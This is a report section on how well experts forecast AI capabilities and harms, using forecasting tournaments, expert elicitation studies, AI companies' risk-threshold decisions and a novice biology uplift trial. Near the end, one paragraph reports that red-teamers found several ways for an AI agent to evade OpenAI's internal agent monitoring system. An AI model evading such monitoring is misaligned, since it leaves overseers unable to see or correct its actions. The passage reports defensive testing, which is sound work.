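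Choosing systems at random for expert review costs much less. An authority could publish fixed criteria and each year draw 5% of the systems that providers had classified as not high-risk. Over five years, each system would have about a 23% chance of being reviewed at least once. In the model, a slightly lower chance, 20%, cut profitable gaming from 25 points to 10. This assumes that the reviewers catch what they are looking for and that the authority knows the systems exist, and New York's agency often does not know. An honest provider would still know its class in advance, but not whether it would have to spend several weeks answering a panel's questions.

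## Whether experts on AI risk are calibrated

Expert review helps only if the experts are calibrated, and the evidence on whether AI specialists are is uneven. Forecasters have a growing record on what models can do, because anyone can check a prediction about a test score, but almost no record on harm, which risk classes are meant to track.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

A 2022 forecasting tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some participants were specialists in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

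| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these give a Brier score of about 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% every time would have scored a better 0.25. But the same general progress lay behind all four results, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four. The forecasters underestimated that progress but overestimated carbon removal, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

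Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did not beat the trend rule.

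The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked in April and May how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

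Other forecasts put AI progress years too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores the panel and several other groups, and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and specialists underestimated it less. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most members' forecasts, but the best models had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

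Some forecasters have done well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who answered a survey at the start of that year. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%) and for a test of machine-learning research, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and 7 points too high for a programming test. Most of them expected rapid progress before the survey began, so a year of rapid progress was bound to make their forecasts look good. It is hard to tell skill from luck until the same people have also made forecasts for a slow year.

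### Forecasts of harm

Classifying the risk of an AI system requires a forecast of harm, and a forecast of capability is only a step toward one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for both. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and 1.5% assuming that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

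Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Most of the forecasts were therefore at least five years too late. Nobody can say whether the fivefold increase in risk they estimated was right. Five years without such an epidemic would be 98.5% likely if the true yearly probability were 0.3%, and 92.7% likely if it were 1.5%, so five such years would barely help distinguish the two figures. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

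A larger study produced much higher estimates for a wider set of harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

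Expected numbers can be added even when events are linked, so those answers imply an average of at least 1.8 catastrophes within five years, although one event could count under several types of risk. Some of these outcomes will be checkable by the end of 2030, such as whether an AI-enabled cyberattack has cost more than $100 billion. People may still disagree about whether there has been a "global democratic collapse", another of the study's examples. According to the study, its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

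The 2022 tournament gives regulators little reason to hope that they can pick out the right experts with short-term test questions, as Cooke's model does. Accuracy on the 38 answered questions had almost no relationship to participants' views on long-term threats. Giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would therefore have improved the group's predictions of test scores but probably left its estimate of long-term risk about the same.

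### From test scores to risk estimates

Researchers have also asked experts about one small step toward harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) described a criminal group attacking a large company, with a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, in order of difficulty, and asked for each task how that chance would change if the group had an AI model that could solve it but nothing harder.

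Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who misunderstood the question. The rest put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The experts worked in two groups, each using a short form of the Delphi method in which they made an estimate, discussed it for five minutes, and then estimated again. The raw answers for the second task show how the discussion affected their estimates.

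| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates before discussion | 35%, 40%, 42%, 55% | 25.1%, 27%, 30% |
| Estimates after discussion | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Average before and after | 43%, then 41.5% | 27.4%, then 27.7% |

The range of answers shrank from 20 points to 10 in Group A and from about 5 points to 1 in Group B, but the gap between the two averages hardly changed. Group A had concluded that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so the model would add little. If the organisers had invited only one of the groups, they might have mistaken its growing agreement for accuracy.

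*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the method to whole attacks. It estimates expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and a single scenario could require 50 estimates from each. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Because the four factors are multiplied, an expert who doubles each one will overstate the expected damage by a factor of 16.

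The researchers had no true answers to check the estimates against, so they tested whether each expert reported more uncertainty when their estimate was further from the group's average, as they probably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts seem to adjust their confidence sensibly and others do not, but the group could still be far from the truth. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

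Experts may disagree most where a mistake would do the most damage. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI answers to people with mental health problems. Their ratings differed from the typical rating by an average of 0.598 points for answers about suicide and 0.461 for answers about attention deficit disorder. The paper suggests that clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive an AI should be. More training in probability would not remove such disagreements.

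Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that useful estimates need experts who know both a field such as virology and how AI is developing, and that few people do. Language models might make up for some of this shortage. In the cybersecurity study, simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Classification depends heavily on conditional questions, such as how much the risk of an attack would rise if a company released a certain model, and it remains open how well AI systems handle these.

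### How companies apply their own thresholds

AI companies have to make these judgments whenever they finish a powerful model. Their safety policies define capability thresholds in words and require stricter safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI's 2023 policy, which Epoch AI quotes, rated a model "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if, among other things, it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that would let anyone with basic training create such a threat. Companies can't test that directly, so they rely on substitutes. *AI and biological risk* lists exams, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, and trials in which people attempt part of the work with and without AI.

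While models are weak, the written threshold works much like a rule. A model that fails an easy exam cannot do the harder task the exam stands for, so the company can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Once models pass, the exam is no longer informative, and the company needs a harder test or a different kind of evidence. Different kinds of evidence can conflict. One model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, but such a model might still be of little use to a beginner doing laboratory work. The threshold's wording doesn't specify how to weigh the two results, so somebody has to decide.

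In 2025, Anthropic's policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May, the company applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. In effect, the company presumed that the model belonged in the higher-risk class unless it could show otherwise.

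Precaution can decide a model's class only while the company is willing to accept the burdens of the higher class. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the model had passed most of the automated tests for a different threshold, on automating AI research, so the tests could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The respondents knew the model well, but they worked for the same company and may have shared blind spots. Nobody had tested how often such surveys are right.

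In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the kind of tests behind it would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Even if the decision was correct, it is weak evidence that the same method will work on the next model.

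Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. In July 2025 they treated ChatGPT agent as "high" in biology without definitive proof, much as Anthropic had done. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) places an alert level below each critical capability level, so that a model gets a closer review before it reaches the critical level. An alert level is more mechanical than a staff survey, but experts still choose the tests and decide how much margin to leave.

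People can forecast both test scores and companies' decisions about risk levels. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk level to "high", and it did. One result is not enough to show that 30% was wrong. The forecast was also about the company's decision, and the model's actual danger could be higher or lower than the level OpenAI chose. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* raises a related objection to capability thresholds in general, which is that a company cannot work out how much its safeguards reduce risk, or whether they are enough, if it never estimates the risk itself.

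### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is the closest thing to an outside check on the 2025 decisions. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks resembling the steps for building a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Claude Opus 4 series, with the safety filters off.

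Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. The researchers estimated from all the tasks combined that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

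In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict what share of novices would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

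The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions about which forecasts best. More importantly, forecasters had underestimated AI on written tests, including one in virology, but overestimated it in laboratory work. A regulator therefore cannot correct experts on AI by raising all their estimates or lowering them all.

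The trial is weaker evidence about later models. So few people finished in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. More practised users might have gained more. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, which held people back in one of the core tasks. By July 2026, AI agents could choose and operate some specialised biological software, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The forum, an industry body, also helped fund the trial.

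The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the project into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result also does not show that Anthropic was wrong to apply ASL-3. The company acted because it could not rule out serious help, and a range that extends to 2.62 does not rule it out either.

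The forecasters' estimates of harm changed only slightly after they saw the trial's results. Before the results came out, their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The answers were also closer together, but by then participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

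That first figure of 0.3% is surprisingly low given the earlier biology study. Experts in that study had said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI had done so by the time of the second survey. Yet the second survey's median was no higher than the earlier study's baseline, even though the second survey asked about a slightly broader set of disasters. The two surveys had different participants, so the experts did not necessarily contradict themselves. Still, the results suggest that a regulator should not base a class boundary on a panel's prediction of how much a future test result would change its estimate.

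### Whether outside assessors could supply the feedback

Defenders of expert judgment can reply that the record is missing partly because nobody has kept one. With each threshold decision, a company could publish probabilities for events that will be settled within months. It might estimate the chance that novices in a repeat of the trial would succeed twice as often with AI as without it, or that outside testers would get past its safeguards within 90 days. Twenty model releases a year with five such questions each would produce 100 forecasts, enough to expose serious overconfidence. Forecasters have already predicted that the success rate with AI would be 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030.

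The questions would need outcomes that the forecasters do not control. The institute's panel, for example, predicts when more than half of its own members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Scoring such a forecast would show how well the experts predict one another, but it would not reveal any error they share. A company that predicts it will not have to reclassify its model has a similar problem, because it also decides whether to reclassify.

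Outside assessors could settle some questions more independently, and in 2026 two companies gave them much closer access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

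This kind of access can produce quick feedback on safeguards. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. By contrast, a mistaken estimate of the chance of an epidemic might go unnoticed for decades.

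Assessors who depend on a company for access may still hesitate to embarrass it, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did with their clients. The arrangement would also test calibration only if the assessors wrote down their probabilities before seeing the company's. Separate estimates would be useful even for harms too rare to score the forecasts against. If the company put the chance that its model could help a novice build a weapon at 2% and the assessors put it at 20%, at least one of them would be badly wrong, and the regulator would know to look more closely before release.
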